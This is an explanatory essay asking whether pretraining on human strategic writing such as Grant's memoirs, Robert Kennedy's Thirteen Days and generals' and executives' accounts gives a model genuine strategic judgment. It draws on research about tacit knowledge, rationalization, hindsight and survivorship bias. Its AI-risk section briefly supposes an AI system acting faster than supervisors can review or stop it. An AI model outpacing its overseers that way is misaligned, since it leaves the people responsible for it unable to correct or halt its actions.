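# Whether imitating human strategic writing yields competent human strategic judgment

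## The question and the ideas it rests on

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn by predicting text. That text includes memoirs, plans, orders, speeches, letters and histories by people who ran wars, companies and governments, or who wrote about those who did. Researchers in AI and strategy have not settled whether this training can give a model the judgment behind the decisions as well as the manner of describing them, or whether the model's judgment could become better than the writers'.

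### A decision and a paragraph about it

A decision from the American Civil War illustrates the question. On the night of May 3, 1863, the Union general Ulysses S. Grant was at Grand Gulf, Mississippi, which the Confederates had just abandoned. He had planned to keep the town, on the river south of the fortress of Vicksburg, as a supply base and send one of his corps to help General Nathaniel Banks take Port Hudson, farther down the river. Their combined force would then move against Vicksburg. But Grant learned from a message that Banks could not reach Port Hudson before May 10 and would have only 15,000 men. He dropped the plan and marched inland, and Vicksburg surrendered on July 4.

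More than twenty years later, Grant explained the choice in one paragraph of *Memoirs of General U. S. Grant, Part 3*. Waiting for Banks, he wrote, would have taken at least a month and brought him fewer than 10,000 extra men, after losses and the guards needed along the river. The enemy would have used the month to fortify and to bring in more men than that. He decided to move without Banks, "cut loose from my base" and destroy the Confederate force behind the city. He added that Henry Halleck, the general-in-chief in Washington, was sure to disapprove, but that no reply could arrive in time to stop him. Emerging Civil War's *You can do a great deal in eight days* (2020) explains that dispatches went by boat to Cairo, Illinois, and from there by telegraph. It gives Grant's estimate of the round trip as eight days.

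A reader of that paragraph could learn to retell it. She could also learn a piece of reasoning that works elsewhere, which is to compare what waiting for help brings you with what it brings the other side. It is much less clear that she could learn when to trust that reasoning. The paragraph does not explain how Grant knew that the countryside would feed his army, or that the Confederate commander, John Pemberton, would be slow to react. Grant was also wrong on one important point. During the march he put Pemberton's force at about 18,000 men, and he learned afterwards that it was nearly 50,000. Someone who reasoned the same way but knew the true figure might sensibly have waited for Banks.

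A language model is in much the same position as this reader, except that it gets an enormous number of such paragraphs.

### What makes a judgment strategic

Strategic judgment is skill at choosing, under uncertainty, among courses of action that take substantial resources and are hard to reverse, usually against opponents and with late, unclear feedback. Each of these conditions is a reason people find the skill hard to acquire.

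Strategists have far fewer cases to learn from than chess players, who can play thousands of games. The Vicksburg campaign, for example, happened only once. In *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer*, March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991) studied how organizations learn from so little history. Organizations interpret rare events, and they have to balance the need to agree on an interpretation against the need to get it right. Those two needs can conflict, and a lesson that everyone in a firm or an army repeats may be false.

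Opponents and allies both respond to a strategist's decisions. *What Makes a Decision Strategic?* argues that a decision is strategic when it is interdependent with other decisions made at the same time, with those of other actors, and with those made later. It rejects the common idea that a strategic decision is just an important one. Grant's choice to give up Grand Gulf as a base was interdependent in all three ways. It changed what his wagons had to carry, its success depended on what Pemberton did next, and it narrowed what Grant could do a week later.

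That narrowing is the drawback of commitment. An army deep in enemy country with three days' rations, for example, cannot easily change its plan. *A Formal Theory of Strategy* defines a strategy as the smallest set of choices that best guides, or forces, all the others, and examines how irreversibility and uncertainty affect which choices belong in the set.

Strategists get feedback late, and it tells them little about whether they chose well. In *Can AI Do Strategy?*, Csaszar, Lee and colleagues (2026) compare strategy with algorithmic trading, where a program's results quickly show whether it beats a human trader. In strategy, results take longer, their causes are harder to identify, and people disagree more about what counts as success. Grant waited two months to learn how his march had turned out, which is a short wait compared with that for a corporate merger. Even then, nobody could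 know whether a joint advance with Banks might also have taken the city, with fewer losses.

### How a language model learns from text

Developers first cut a vast body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model reads the tokens so far and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training then compares this guess with the token that actually follows, and adjusts the numbers inside the model so that the true token would have been a little more probable. For a text with tokens x₁ to x_T, the quantity that training pushes down is

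L = −Σ ln p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}),

the sum, over all positions, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token. Suppose a model has read Grant's sentence as far as "I therefore determined to" and gives the true next word, "move", a probability of 0.1. That word adds 2.30 to the loss. Once training has raised the probability to 0.5, it adds only 0.69. Repeated over trillions of tokens, this is pretraining, the first and largest stage of a model's education.

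The formula doesn't measure whether the march was wise. If Grant had lost his army and still written the same sentence, the model's penalty on "move" would have been exactly the same. A model may well learn from histories that the campaign succeeded, but only as one more thing to predict.

A model can be better than people at predicting text and still be far worse at what the text is about. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) had people and models guess the next token of ordinary web text. The people did consistently worse than even small models such as GPT-2-large, which could barely sustain a coherent argument for a page. It does not follow that the gap in competence will persist as models grow.

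Post-training shapes a pretrained model with chosen examples, human ratings or rewards. It commonly starts with example answers, which the model learns to predict just as it learned to predict web pages. People then compare the model's own answers, and training shifts the model toward the ones they prefer. Developers also use reinforcement learning, which makes the model's actions more likely when they earn a higher reward, for instance when a program it wrote passes its tests.

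Imitation means training a model to give the output that a demonstrator gave, with no reward for how well that output worked. A demonstrator is a person, such as Grant or Halleck, whose recorded words or choices the model learns to reproduce. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) counts both pretraining and training on example answers as imitation. It treats next-token prediction as the counterpart of behavior cloning, an older method in which a machine learns to repeat recorded actions, such as a driver's. The definition excludes training on ratings and rewards. The leading models of 2026 have been trained both ways, so when one of them makes a good decision, we can't tell from the decision alone which kind of training produced it.

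### Writing like a strategist, choosing like one, choosing well

People often say a model "can do strategy" without specifying which of three abilities they mean. The model might write like Grant, in short, plain sentences full of distances and troop numbers. It might make the choices Grant would have made, such as deciding to march inland given what he knew on the night of May 3. Or it might choose well, by picking the course with the best prospects given the information available, whether or not Grant picked it.

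The first of these can be mistaken for the other two. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) examined models trained to reproduce ChatGPT's answers. Human raters liked them, largely because the answers were fluent, confident and well organized, and raters without expertise often mistook answers that sounded right for correct ones. But when the training examples resembled a particular test of factual questions, the models closed much of the gap with ChatGPT on that test. So imitation can transfer some competence as well as style, at least when the examples focus directly on the skill. However, these models were imitating another model, and factual questions, unlike Grant's problem, have answers that anyone can check.

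Csaszar and colleagues, who study strategy, write that current models' proposals rival those of seasoned professionals as plausible strategic narratives and options. A reader can judge plausibility on the spot, but it doesn't establish whether a proposal would have worked.

Choosing what a strategist would choose is also difficult because strategists disagree. Emerging Civil War recounts that when Halleck finally answered on May 11, he urged Grant to join forces with Banks if he could. William T. Sherman, a capable general who commanded one of Grant's corps, wanted him to halt all the troops until the army had more wagons. All three men were experienced commanders who left their views on paper. A model that predicts text well will produce the march for Grant, the junction for Halleck and the halt for Sherman. Prediction alone doesn't favor any of these answers, so someone has to ask for Grant's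 or post-training has to favor it.

The surrender of Vicksburg does not prove that Grant chose well. He won even though his estimate of the enemy's strength was off by some 30,000 men, and a bad decision can succeed by luck. Telling good judgment from luck would require many comparable decisions with known results, which are rare in strategy.

### Orders, memoirs and histories

Strategic writing is text by or about people who make such choices, and some of it is much closer to the decision than the rest. The closest texts are the orders, dispatches, letters and minutes that people write at the time, before anyone knows the outcome. Grant wrote to Sherman on May 3, 1863, the same day as the decision at Grand Gulf, and the letter reads quite differently from the memoir. "My base is now at this point," he writes, and he asks for 120 wagons to carry rations from Grand Gulf, including 100,000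 pounds of bacon. He doesn't mention Banks or any plan to cut loose from his base. Grant may not have read Banks's message yet, but the text doesn't show whether he had.

Documents from the time are not neutral either, since their writers usually wanted something from their readers. According to Emerging Civil War, Grant's report to Halleck that night dwelt on the troops' good health and the plentiful forage before mentioning the change of plan. On May 11 Grant warned that Halleck might not hear from him for several days, which the article interprets as cover, but he kept sending almost daily updates.

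A memoir is written afterward, by someone who knows how events turned out. In the paragraph about May 3, Grant writes that he decided there and then to leave his base. In the next chapter, he says he "finally" decided to cut loose altogether after the battle of Raymond, on May 12. In a later chapter, he adds a political motive for the campaign that is missing from the May 3 paragraph: the elections of 1862 had gone against the war, volunteers had nearly stopped coming forward, and a retreat would have made the draft impossible to enforce.

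The histories and case studies that other people write are farthest away. According to an account on House Divided, a Dickinson College site on the Civil War era, the army cut loose from anything like a base of supplies. Rubis and Ryan (2016), in *Cutting loose with expeditionary logistics in the Vicksburg Campaign*, object that many readers have taken Grant's phrase too literally. Wagon trains under armed escort kept carrying ammunition, medical supplies, coffee and hardtack inland from Grand Gulf, and on May 14 a train of more than 200 wagons reached the outskirts of Raymond. In an interview with HistoryNet, a historian of the campaign calls the severed supply line one of the great myths of the war.

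Accounts further from the events are therefore not always less accurate. Here the most recent histories correct the memoir, partly by going back to the orders. But someone who learned generalship from the memoir's paragraph and its popular retellings would learn that an army can leave its supplies behind, which is a bolder lesson than the one Grant practiced. The pretraining formula has no term for an account's accuracy or its distance from the events, so it scores tokens from the bacon order and tokens from the legend in the same way.

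### Why the answer matters for AI risk

AI safety researchers study how advanced AI systems might cause serious harm, and many of the dangers they consider involve a system that outmaneuvers the people who oppose it. If competent human judgment can be copied from text, this might not require superhuman insight. Software can work through a problem much faster than a committee can, and whoever controls it can run thousands of copies at once, so a model with only the judgment of a capable staff officer or executive could still amount to a formidable organization. Speed also makes a system harder to stop. During Grant's eight days, Halleck had the authority to stop him but not the time, and supervisors would be in the same position if an AI system acted faster than they could review its actions. If text conveys only the manner of good judgment, the more immediate danger is that people will hand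 serious decisions to a model because it sounds like a general. Real strategic skill would then have to come from some other kind of training, probably one that uses results.

### The opposed answers

People who expect imitation to work argue that a model can't accurately predict what strategists write, across millions of documents, without learning the considerations that guided them. Some also argue that a model trained on many strategists can avoid the mistakes peculiar to each, and so make better choices than any of them.

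Skeptics reply that the writing omits much of what the writers knew, tidies up the rest and favors winners, and that imitation cannot correct these flaws because it ignores results. A few, including Teppo Felin in the 2026 debate among strategy scholars that Csaszar and colleagues introduce, think the problem is more fundamental, because a model recombines patterns from the past while strategy requires reasoning toward a future that does not yet exist.

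## What strategists leave out or rewrite when they explain their decisions

The skeptics complain that strategic writing can omit what a strategist knew and misstate his reasons. A model trained on Grant's writing may lack knowledge he never put into words, and if he gave a reason that wasn't his real one, the model can learn it as easily as anything true. Psychologists have studied both problems, though mostly in people with far less at stake than a general.

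### Knowledge that stays unspoken

Michael Polanyi, who coined the term "tacit knowledge," begins *Tacit Knowing* (1962) with a cyclist who knows how to keep her balance but cannot explain how she does it. He argues that whenever we attend to one thing, we rely on our awareness of many others. The cyclist, for example, watches the road while relying on small sensations of tilt. We can name what we attend to, but according to Polanyi we are uncertain or wholly ignorant of the things we merely rely on. If we turn our full attention to those things, they lose their meaning, much as a pianist who starts watching her own fingers may lose track of the piece.

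A commander is in the same position. He focuses on what the enemy will do next, and relies on clues such as the tone of a scout's report, the state of a road and how this opponent behaved last time. Afterward he can report his conclusion and only the clues he happened to notice. In *On War* (1832), the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz called the ability to reach such conclusions coup d'oeil, French for a glance. Officers had used the term for sizing up ground by eye. Clausewitz extended it to the mind's eye, meaning the quick recognition of a truth that most people would miss or see only after long study. Grant's unexplained belief that Pemberton would react slowly looks like an example.

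What a person can't describe while relying on it might still be worked out by an observer, or by the person herself later with help, so Polanyi's argument proves less than people sometimes take from it. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), Polanyi even stated the rule that cyclists follow, which is to steer into the fall along a curve that depends on their tilt and speed. His point was that nobody learns to ride from the rule, because a rider has no time to calculate. A fast enough machine might not face that human obstacle.

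### The Army's attempt to write it down

In the 1990s, psychologists at Yale and officers who taught at West Point tried to collect tacit knowledge from the US Army. They used a looser definition than Polanyi's, counting knowledge as tacit if it was about what to do, served a goal that people valued, and was learned with little help from teachers or books. Much of this knowledge could therefore be put into words, even though it had gone unstated.

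For *Tacit Knowledge in Military Leadership*, Horvath, Williams and colleagues (1994) searched leadership research, military trade journals, "lessons learned" publications and memoirs for what leaders know about how to lead. The research was almost useless for this purpose. One standard handbook devoted less than one of its 923 pages to the subject. The journals and memoirs were better, but still a relatively poor source compared with talking to officers. They yielded maxims such as "Look for opportunities to remain silent," which doesn't explain how to recognize those opportunities, the hard part. This gives some reason to doubt that a model can acquire judgment from what practitioners publish.

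A companion report, *Tacit Knowledge in Military Leadership* (Horvath, Forsythe and colleagues, 1994), describes the interviews with 81 officers who led platoons, companies or battalions. Each officer told a story about learning something that the Army does not teach, and the interviewers pressed for the lesson. One battalion commander had noticed that his company commanders accepted missions too big for their units because they wanted top ratings. One company had worked overtime for two weeks on a job that would have taken two days with help from the battalion. The researchers turned this into a rule. When company commanders badly want to succeed, hate asking for help and take on more than they can handle, the battalion commander should make them assess their resources before they accept a mission. A panel of three senior officers, with 72 years of experience between them, revised the rules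 and settled on 174.

So some tacit knowledge can be written down, which counts against the strong claim that text can never hold it. But the process took a lot of work and lost a good deal of the knowledge. Identifying and coding the rules required about 200 hours, on top of the interviews. Two raters separately judged whether each of 48 stories contained any tacit knowledge, and they agreed on only 35. Some officers were sure that an experience had taught them something but could not state the lesson even when prompted. Nearly nine in ten interviews with battalion commanders produced at least one rule, but only six in ten with platoon leaders did. The younger officers may have known less or been less able to say what they knew.

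Officers' explanations are also simpler than what they know. In their literature review, Horvath and colleagues give the example of a subordinate with bad news for the boss. The subordinate waits because it is Monday morning, rain spoiled the boss's golf the day before, and his staff are being careful around him. An officer writing a memoir would probably reduce this to advice about choosing the right moment.

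The researchers then tested whether their rules had anything to do with good leadership. Hedlund, Horvath and colleagues (1998), in *Tacit Knowledge in Military Leadership*, gave a test built from the interviews to 562 officers in 44 battalions. One question concerned a battalion commander who takes out his anger on whoever brings bad news. Officers rated possible responses from 1 to 9, including bringing a solution along with each problem and telling him as little as possible. Since no answer key existed, the researchers measured each officer's distance from a group of experts, whom they chose from officers with outstanding records:

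D = Σ (r_i − m_i)² / s_i.

Here r_i is the officer's rating of response i, m_i is the experts' average rating and s_i is the standard deviation of the experts' ratings, so responses the experts disagreed on counted less. The researchers also corrected for some officers using more of the scale than others. A smaller distance meant more tacit knowledge.

Officers' tacit-knowledge scores correlated weakly with their colleagues' ratings of them. Among platoon leaders, the correlations with superiors' ratings of leadership were 0.14 to 0.20, and there was no reliable correlation with peers' ratings. Among company commanders, the correlations with peers' ratings were 0.19 for overall leadership and 0.20 for getting tasks done. A correlation of 0.20 means that the scores account for 4 percent of the variation in the ratings. For battalion commanders, the correlation with superiors' overall ratings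 reached 0.42, but that figure comes from only 24 officers. Still, the test predicted ratings better than a verbal reasoning test did, and months in the job did not predict them among platoon leaders or company commanders.

This study did not measure outcomes. The score measures agreement with officers the Army had promoted, and the ratings record other officers' opinions, so someone could do well on both by knowing what the Army likes. The study also excluded tactics, and its most senior subjects each commanded about 700 soldiers. Its findings provide very little evidence about whether Grant could have written down how he chose to march on Vicksburg.

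Hedlund and colleagues' account of why useful knowledge goes unspoken helps in judging how much of the loss is permanent. A commander may recognize a promising arrangement of forces that he cannot define, or carry out a practiced routine without noticing it, and writing is unlikely to capture much of either. Some knowledge he could easily describe, such as his superior's moods, but hardly anyone else could use it. Other knowledge is divided among the quartermaster, the scout and the general, so no single memoir can contain all of it, but a reader with all three men's papers could assemble more of it than any of them had.

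### Reasons that were not the reasons

The other loss occurs when people do explain themselves. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported a study in which 52 shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings on a table. Shoppers preferred the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair. None of them mentioned position when they gave their reasons, and when the interviewer suggested it, virtually all denied that it could have mattered.

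In another of their experiments, students memorized pairs of words, some of which had a hidden connection to a later question. Those who had learned "ocean" and "moon", for instance, were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Across all the questions, the word pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answers, from 10 to 20 percent. The students explained their choice by saying that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

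Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often don't observe the causes of their choices and instead pick reasons that their culture considers plausible. That is why outsiders who hear only a description of the situation tend to offer the same reasons. If strategists do this too, their writing contains the reasons that soldiers or executives find respectable, and a model that learns to predict that writing will become very good at producing them.

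*Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), by K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, argued that people report their thoughts fairly accurately when they think aloud during a task, but less reliably when someone later asks them why they did what they did. This is a reason to trust minutes more than memoirs, though minutes can also leave things out.

In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for an explanation. In 3 of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand over the other face. Participants noticed about 13 percent of the switches at once, and about 26 percent counting those who said afterward that they had suspected something. When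 they missed a switch, they justified a choice they had not made. One man said he liked earrings, although the woman he had originally chosen wore none. Explanations of switched choices were about as specific and confident as explanations of real ones, so a reader with only the text could not have told them apart.

Choosing between two strangers' faces takes seconds and has no consequences. A general who has planned for weeks will remember marching inland, but he may well forget why he did, especially once he knows how the march ended.

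In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), Baruch Fischhoff measured how knowing an outcome changes people's estimates of how likely it was. His subjects read a short account of the 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, then estimated how likely each of four possible outcomes had been. Subjects who weren't told the result gave a British victory a probability of about 34 percent, while those told that the British had won gave it 57 percent. Subjects told that the Gurkhas had won gave that outcome 38 percent, compared with 21 percent among the uninformed. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the result, and they still gave it too high a probability.

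Hindsight also distorts people's memories of their own forecasts. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth had students estimate the chances of various outcomes. When the students later tried to recall their estimates, most remembered giving higher chances than they had to the events they believed had happened. Memoirists have to recall their earlier judgments after a much longer interval. Hindsight could explain why Grant's memoir gives two dates for his decision to cut loose from his base, but so could careless writing.

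### Robert Kennedy and the missiles in Turkey

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is one of the few events for which historians can check a memoir line by line against what people said at the time. After American spy planes photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba, President John F. Kennedy and a group of advisers known as ExComm spent nearly two weeks discussing what to do. Kennedy imposed a naval blockade, and on October 28 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles. The president's brother Robert, the attorney general and a member of ExComm, wrote the best-known inside account, *Thirteen Days* (Kennedy, 1969). Theodore Sorensen, the president's speechwriter, completed the manuscript after Robert Kennedy's assassination, according to History News Network.

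The president had secretly recorded the meetings. Sheldon Stern, then historian at the Kennedy Library, was the first person outside the group to hear the tapes, and he initially believed Robert Kennedy's book. His comparison of the book with the tapes appears in History News Network's *The Cuban Missile Crisis ExComm Meetings*. Robert Kennedy writes that he supported a blockade, but on the tapes he kept pressing for an invasion, which he called the last chance to destroy Fidel Castro. He also claims that the group spent more of the first five days on the morality of attacking a small country than on any other matter. He did raise the question, but Stern calls the claim completely untrue. Kennedy writes that Secretary of State Dean Rusk often could not attend, but Rusk attended 19 of the 20 recorded meetings and was the only member who openly challenged Kennedy's aggressive proposals.

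An accurate quotation can misrepresent a strategist's position when its context is missing. On the first day of the Cuban missile crisis, Robert Kennedy warned that bombing the missile sites and airfields would "kill an awful lot of people." His biographer Arthur Schlesinger found the remark in Kennedy's private papers and quoted it in 1978 as evidence that he had favored restraint from the start. On the recording, Kennedy complains that bombing would be too weak and goes on to demand a full invasion. Schlesinger could not have known this because the tapes were still secret.

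The most consequential difference is in how the crisis ended. On October 26, Khrushchev offered to remove the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. The next day he publicly demanded that the Americans also withdraw their Jupiter missiles from Turkey. In the book, Robert Kennedy proposes ignoring the second message and accepting the first, and Khrushchev gives way. Historians call this the Trollope ploy, after a plot device in an Anthony Trollope novel. American Diplomacy's *Robert Kennedy and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2007) describes both the traditional story and the secret pledge that accompanied the reply.

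History News Network's *The Cuban Missile Crisis and the Trollope Ploy Myth*, also by Stern, reconstructs the events from the tapes. The president doubted that the ploy would work, because Khrushchev could hardly retreat from a public demand. Nearly all his advisers opposed a trade. He then met seven members of the group for about twenty minutes with the recorder off. Rusk suggested making secrecy a condition, the president agreed, and the others reluctantly went along.

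Robert Kennedy took the offer to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, who reported to Moscow that night. *Dobrynin's Cable to the Soviet Foreign Ministry* (1962) describes Kennedy's warning about the loss of an American plane and the military's demand to return fire. It also records the offer to remove the Jupiters from Turkey in four or five months, provided that both sides kept quiet about it.

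Both brothers then protected the secret. On October 28 the president telephoned his three living predecessors and told them that Khrushchev had dropped the demand for a trade. On October 29 Dobrynin delivered a letter from Khrushchev that mentioned the trade. Robert Kennedy handed it back, explaining that such a document could "cause irreparable harm to my political career." The National Security Archive prints the cable beside the memoir's version of the meeting with Dobrynin, which it labels "edited." Sorensen, who edited the memoir, said at a conference in Moscow in 1989 that Robert Kennedy's diary had been explicit about the deal and that he had taken this out.

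A reader who learns crisis bargaining from *Thirteen Days* will conclude that a leader should answer the offer he likes, ignore the other offer and stand firm. The fuller record supports almost the opposite lesson: find out what the other side needs, concede it privately and let both leaders save face. The book has been in print since 1969, and Stern describes it as the template for virtually all discussion of the crisis, so a great deal of other writing repeats the wrong lesson.

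The historian Matthew Hayes disputed Stern's picture of Robert Kennedy in 2019, arguing that Kennedy saw it as his job to press every option, including invasion, and that he helped win the others over to the blockade. Stern answers that Kennedy's tone on the tapes was scornful, and that even after seeing Dobrynin he wrote to his brother, "if we go in we go in hard." Recordings capture what people said, so they can't fully settle what Kennedy believed. Hayes and Stern both accept that Kennedy gave Dobrynin a secret assurance about the Jupiters, so their dispute doesn't cast doubt on the trade.

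Unlike the shoppers in the stocking study, who did not know what had influenced their choice, Kennedy and Sorensen knew about the trade and hid it. Both cases are post-hoc rationalization, an explanation that is made up after a decision and does not report what caused it. Both equally mislead a reader who has only the explanation.

### Defeated generals and company letters

German generals had stronger motives than Kennedy's for rewriting their decisions. After 1945 the US Army employed many of them to write studies of the war under Franz Halder, who had been chief of the German army's general staff until 1942. Halder published a pamphlet in 1949 on Hitler as a commander, and Field Marshal Erich von Manstein published *Lost Victories* in 1955. Both men blamed the defeat largely on Hitler's interference with professional soldiers. But Halder had written in his diary on July 3, 1941, less than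 two weeks into the invasion of the Soviet Union, that it was probably no exaggeration to call the campaign won. Geoffrey Megargee's *Inside Hitler's High Command* (2000) uses wartime records to show that the generals shared many of Hitler's misjudgments, especially about supply and intelligence. A student of the memoirs would miss these errors and learn that experts should overrule amateurs.

Companies also slant their explanations, though more mildly. In *Attributions in the Board Room* (1983), James Bettman and Barton Weitz examined explanations of performance in 181 letters to shareholders from 1972, a good year for American business, and 1974, a recession year. Companies attributed bad results to outside causes more often than they did good results. Some of those explanations were surely true, given the recession.

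A reader also can't correct for managers' vanity by always shifting some of the blame back to the company. Gerald Salancik and James Meindl followed 18 companies over 18 years for *Corporate Attributions as Strategic Illusions of Management Control* (1984). Managers of companies with erratic results were more willing to accept responsibility for bad outcomes as well as good ones. Salancik and Meindl interpret this as an attempt by managers who had little control to look as if they had it.

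### How much other records can repair

People who expect imitation to work can argue that these cases support their view. We know that *Thirteen Days* is misleading because tapes and a cable also exist, and we know about Halder's misjudgment because he kept a diary. A model is trained on the memoir, the cable, the transcript and the historians' debate. Rival authors also have reason to expose each other, and someone who has read hundreds of memoirs can learn what memoirists tend to hide.

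Such inference was possible even before the best evidence appeared. Bernstein (1980), in *Cuban Missile Crisis*, asked whether the president had really rejected the trade while the tapes were still secret. The reply is therefore a good one against deliberate concealment, provided that somebody else knew the hidden fact and wrote it down. The missile crisis involved a foreign ambassador who reported to his own superiors and a president who taped his advisers, but most boards of directors have neither. The correction was also slow, because historians could not use the recordings until the late 1990s.

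Comparing accounts can reveal a disagreement without resolving it. Participants and scholars disagree about who suggested answering Khrushchev's first letter. According to History News Network, they have credited Robert Kennedy, the former ambassador Llewellyn Thompson, the national security adviser McGeorge Bundy and a State Department official. Using tapes also requires judgment. In History News Network's *Capturing History as it Really Happened in October 1962 (Part 1)*, Stern concedes that even a supposedly verbatim transcript is partly subjective. He also exposed serious errors in the meeting transcripts published in 1997, and a better set replaced them in 2001. Any text that relied on the earlier set may still contain its mistakes.

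Documents from the time are a good remedy for hindsight, but they help much less when someone was sincerely wrong about his reasons from the beginning. The minutes would record the wrong reasons, and his colleagues would probably find them convincing because they share his ideas about what counts as a good reason. Nisbett and Wilson discovered the effect of position by counting what dozens of people chose from the same table, not by reading explanations more carefully. A reader of strategic texts could likewise ignore what commanders said and look for what their choices had in common. But no two commanders ever faced the same situation, and the record often omits facts that were available to them.

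That method is also the main hope of recovering what nobody put into words. If the papers show what Grant could see and what he then ordered in enough situations, a reader might infer a rule he followed but could not have stated. The Yale and Army researchers describe tacit knowledge as something that others must often infer from actions or statements, but they could also question living officers and ask what happened next. Nobody can question Grant now, and if neither he nor anyone around him recorded what made him expect Pemberton to be slow, comparing more accounts of the campaign will not reveal it.

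## Which strategies are recorded and whether their results are known

A model could learn bad strategy from what strategists write even if they all explained their reasons honestly and completely. People write about some decisions much more readily than others. They often can't tell how the decisions they write about turned out, and they never know what the alternatives would have led to.

### How a record can reverse a ranking

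Survivorship is the distortion that results when successes are more likely than failures to be recorded. Jerker Denrell, who studies how organizations learn, analyzed it in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003). Firms that do badly tend to close or change course, so anyone who looks at an industry sees mostly firms that did well, and business books then concentrate on the best of those. Suppose cautious firms all earn 2, while half the risky firms earn 10 and the other half lose 6, so that both groups average 2. Once the losing firms have closed, the remaining risky firms average 10, and risk seems to raise earnings although on average it made no difference. Denrell argues that the same process makes putting all of a firm's resources in one place, and even acting on poor information, look more effective than it is.

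Krakovsky (2004) reports that Denrell got the idea at a seminar. The speaker said that people who had founded several companies were unusually persistent and good at winning support from skeptics. Denrell thought a person would also need these qualities to fail spectacularly, since someone who drops a bad idea early, or can't raise money for it, doesn't lose much.

In that example the risky strategy was no worse than the cautious one. The record can also favor a strategy that really is worse. Suppose a bold strategy gains 10 with a probability of 20 percent and loses 5 otherwise, so that its true average is −2. A cautious strategy always gains 2. Writers cover 90 percent of gains and 5 percent of losses. Of 1,000 bold attempts, 200 succeed and 180 of those get written up, while 800 fail and only 40 of those do. The average in the record is

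(180 × 10 − 40 × 5) / 220 ≈ +7.3.

The cautious strategy still averages 2 in the record, so a reader would prefer the bold one, which on average loses money.

The ranking reverses only if writers cover losses less than about 29 percent as often as gains. If they covered losses half as often as gains, the bold strategy would average 0 in the record, which is higher than its true average but still below 2.

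Pretraining does not teach a language model to correct such a record. About 82 percent of the written accounts of the bold strategy end in a gain, so a model given the first half of one should predict a gain with that probability. Pretraining would penalize it for using the true probability of 20 percent instead.

Experiments suggest that people hold back failures even when they have little to be embarrassed about. In *Hidden failures*, Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach (2020) had people play a game with three boxes, containing a loss of one cent, a gain of 20 cents and a gain of 80 cents. Players learned where the loss and the smaller gain were, and could reveal one of the two locations to the next player. Revealing the loss is more helpful, because the next player is then certain to win either 20 or 80 cents, an average of 50. A player who knows only where the 20 cents are can take them or gamble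 on the other two boxes, which average about 40. Across several versions of the game, players revealed the loss less often than they should have. Teachers were also less willing to share what they had learned from failures than from successes. Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach attribute this mainly to people not noticing that a failure contains useful information.

*The Failure Gap* (2026), by Eskreis-Winkler and two colleagues, found that people underestimate how common failure is in more than 30 areas, and that failure is underreported relative to success. For instance, people think one weapon gets past airport security for every five that do. These studies make survivorship bias in strategic writing likely, but they didn't count military campaigns or corporate plans, so they don't show whether the bias there is strong enough to reverse a ranking.

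### The most spectacular winners

Studying only the greatest strategists would avoid the problem if nobody could get that far by luck, which depends on how luck operates. *When More Selection is Worse* (Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, 2017) simulated 50 firms, each with an even chance of high or low skill. A firm's performance was its skill (1 for high, 0 for low) plus an amount of luck that it drew once and then kept. In every period, new firms replaced the worst-performing tenth.

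The share of skilled firms kept rising when luck followed a bell curve. When luck followed a long-tailed distribution, in which enormous strokes of luck occasionally occur, the share rose at first but then fell back to nearly half. Firms that had survived 100 periods were then less likely to be skilled than firms that had survived 20.

A short calculation explains the difference. With the long-tailed distribution, the odds that a firm with performance p is skilled are

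(1 + p²) / (1 + (p − 1)²).

For a performance of 2, the odds that the firm is skilled are 2.5 to 1. For a performance of 10, they are only about 1.2 to 1, because a firm that did so well must have been extremely lucky whether it was skilled or not. With the bell curve, the odds at 10 would be more than 13,000 to 1, because luck alone would almost never produce such a high performance.

In a model that Denrell and Liu published in 2012, the very top performers can be worse than those just below them. *A normative theory of luck* (2023) explains that earlier rounds of selection have removed the weakest competitors, so those who remain differ little in merit. They differ much more in how strongly early success leads to further success, as when a popular song gets more airplay because it is popular. The top places then go mostly to those whose early luck was amplified in this way. Liu found a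 similar pattern among 8,297 acts on the American pop charts between 1980 and 2008. Acts that reached positions 22 to 30 had the best predicted rank for their next single, better than acts that had reached the top 20.

Early luck may stay with generals, as it does with pop singers, because a victory can bring a bigger army and a better staff. Drugov, Meyer and Möller (2026), in *Selecting the Best*, show mathematically that even the best-designed promotion contests favor whoever does well early, and so make early luck persist. But when Denrell and colleagues had their firms draw new luck in every period, long survival became good evidence of skill again. Grant fought his later campaigns against other generals and on other ground, so his luck in them was at least partly new. We can therefore reasonably think he was better than most, and *A normative theory of luck* accepts that copying the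 successful often helps. But his fame is a poor measure of how much better he was, and we can't tell from it which of his habits were good.

### How results color the description of a leader

Even when failed strategies are recorded, writers describe the same conduct differently once they know how it turned out. According to Krakovsky, Denrell finds that people call a decision visionary or reckless depending on whether it worked. This is the halo effect, in which a general impression influences judgments about particular qualities.

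*Misunderstanding the Nature of Company Performance* (Rosenzweig, 2007) describes how commentators judged Dell, the computer maker. *Fortune* ranked Dell as the world's most admired company in 2005. When its results slipped two years later, commentators decided it had been complacent, although its managers had long expected their advantage to fade and had moved into printers, storage and televisions. Rosenzweig suspects that if they had moved into a less related business, such as consulting, and failed, the press would have accused them of arrogance.

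The psychologist Barry Staw produced the effect experimentally by telling some groups that they had done well at a task and others that they had done badly, although all had done about equally well. Members who believed that their group had done well remembered it as more cohesive, more open to change and better at communicating.

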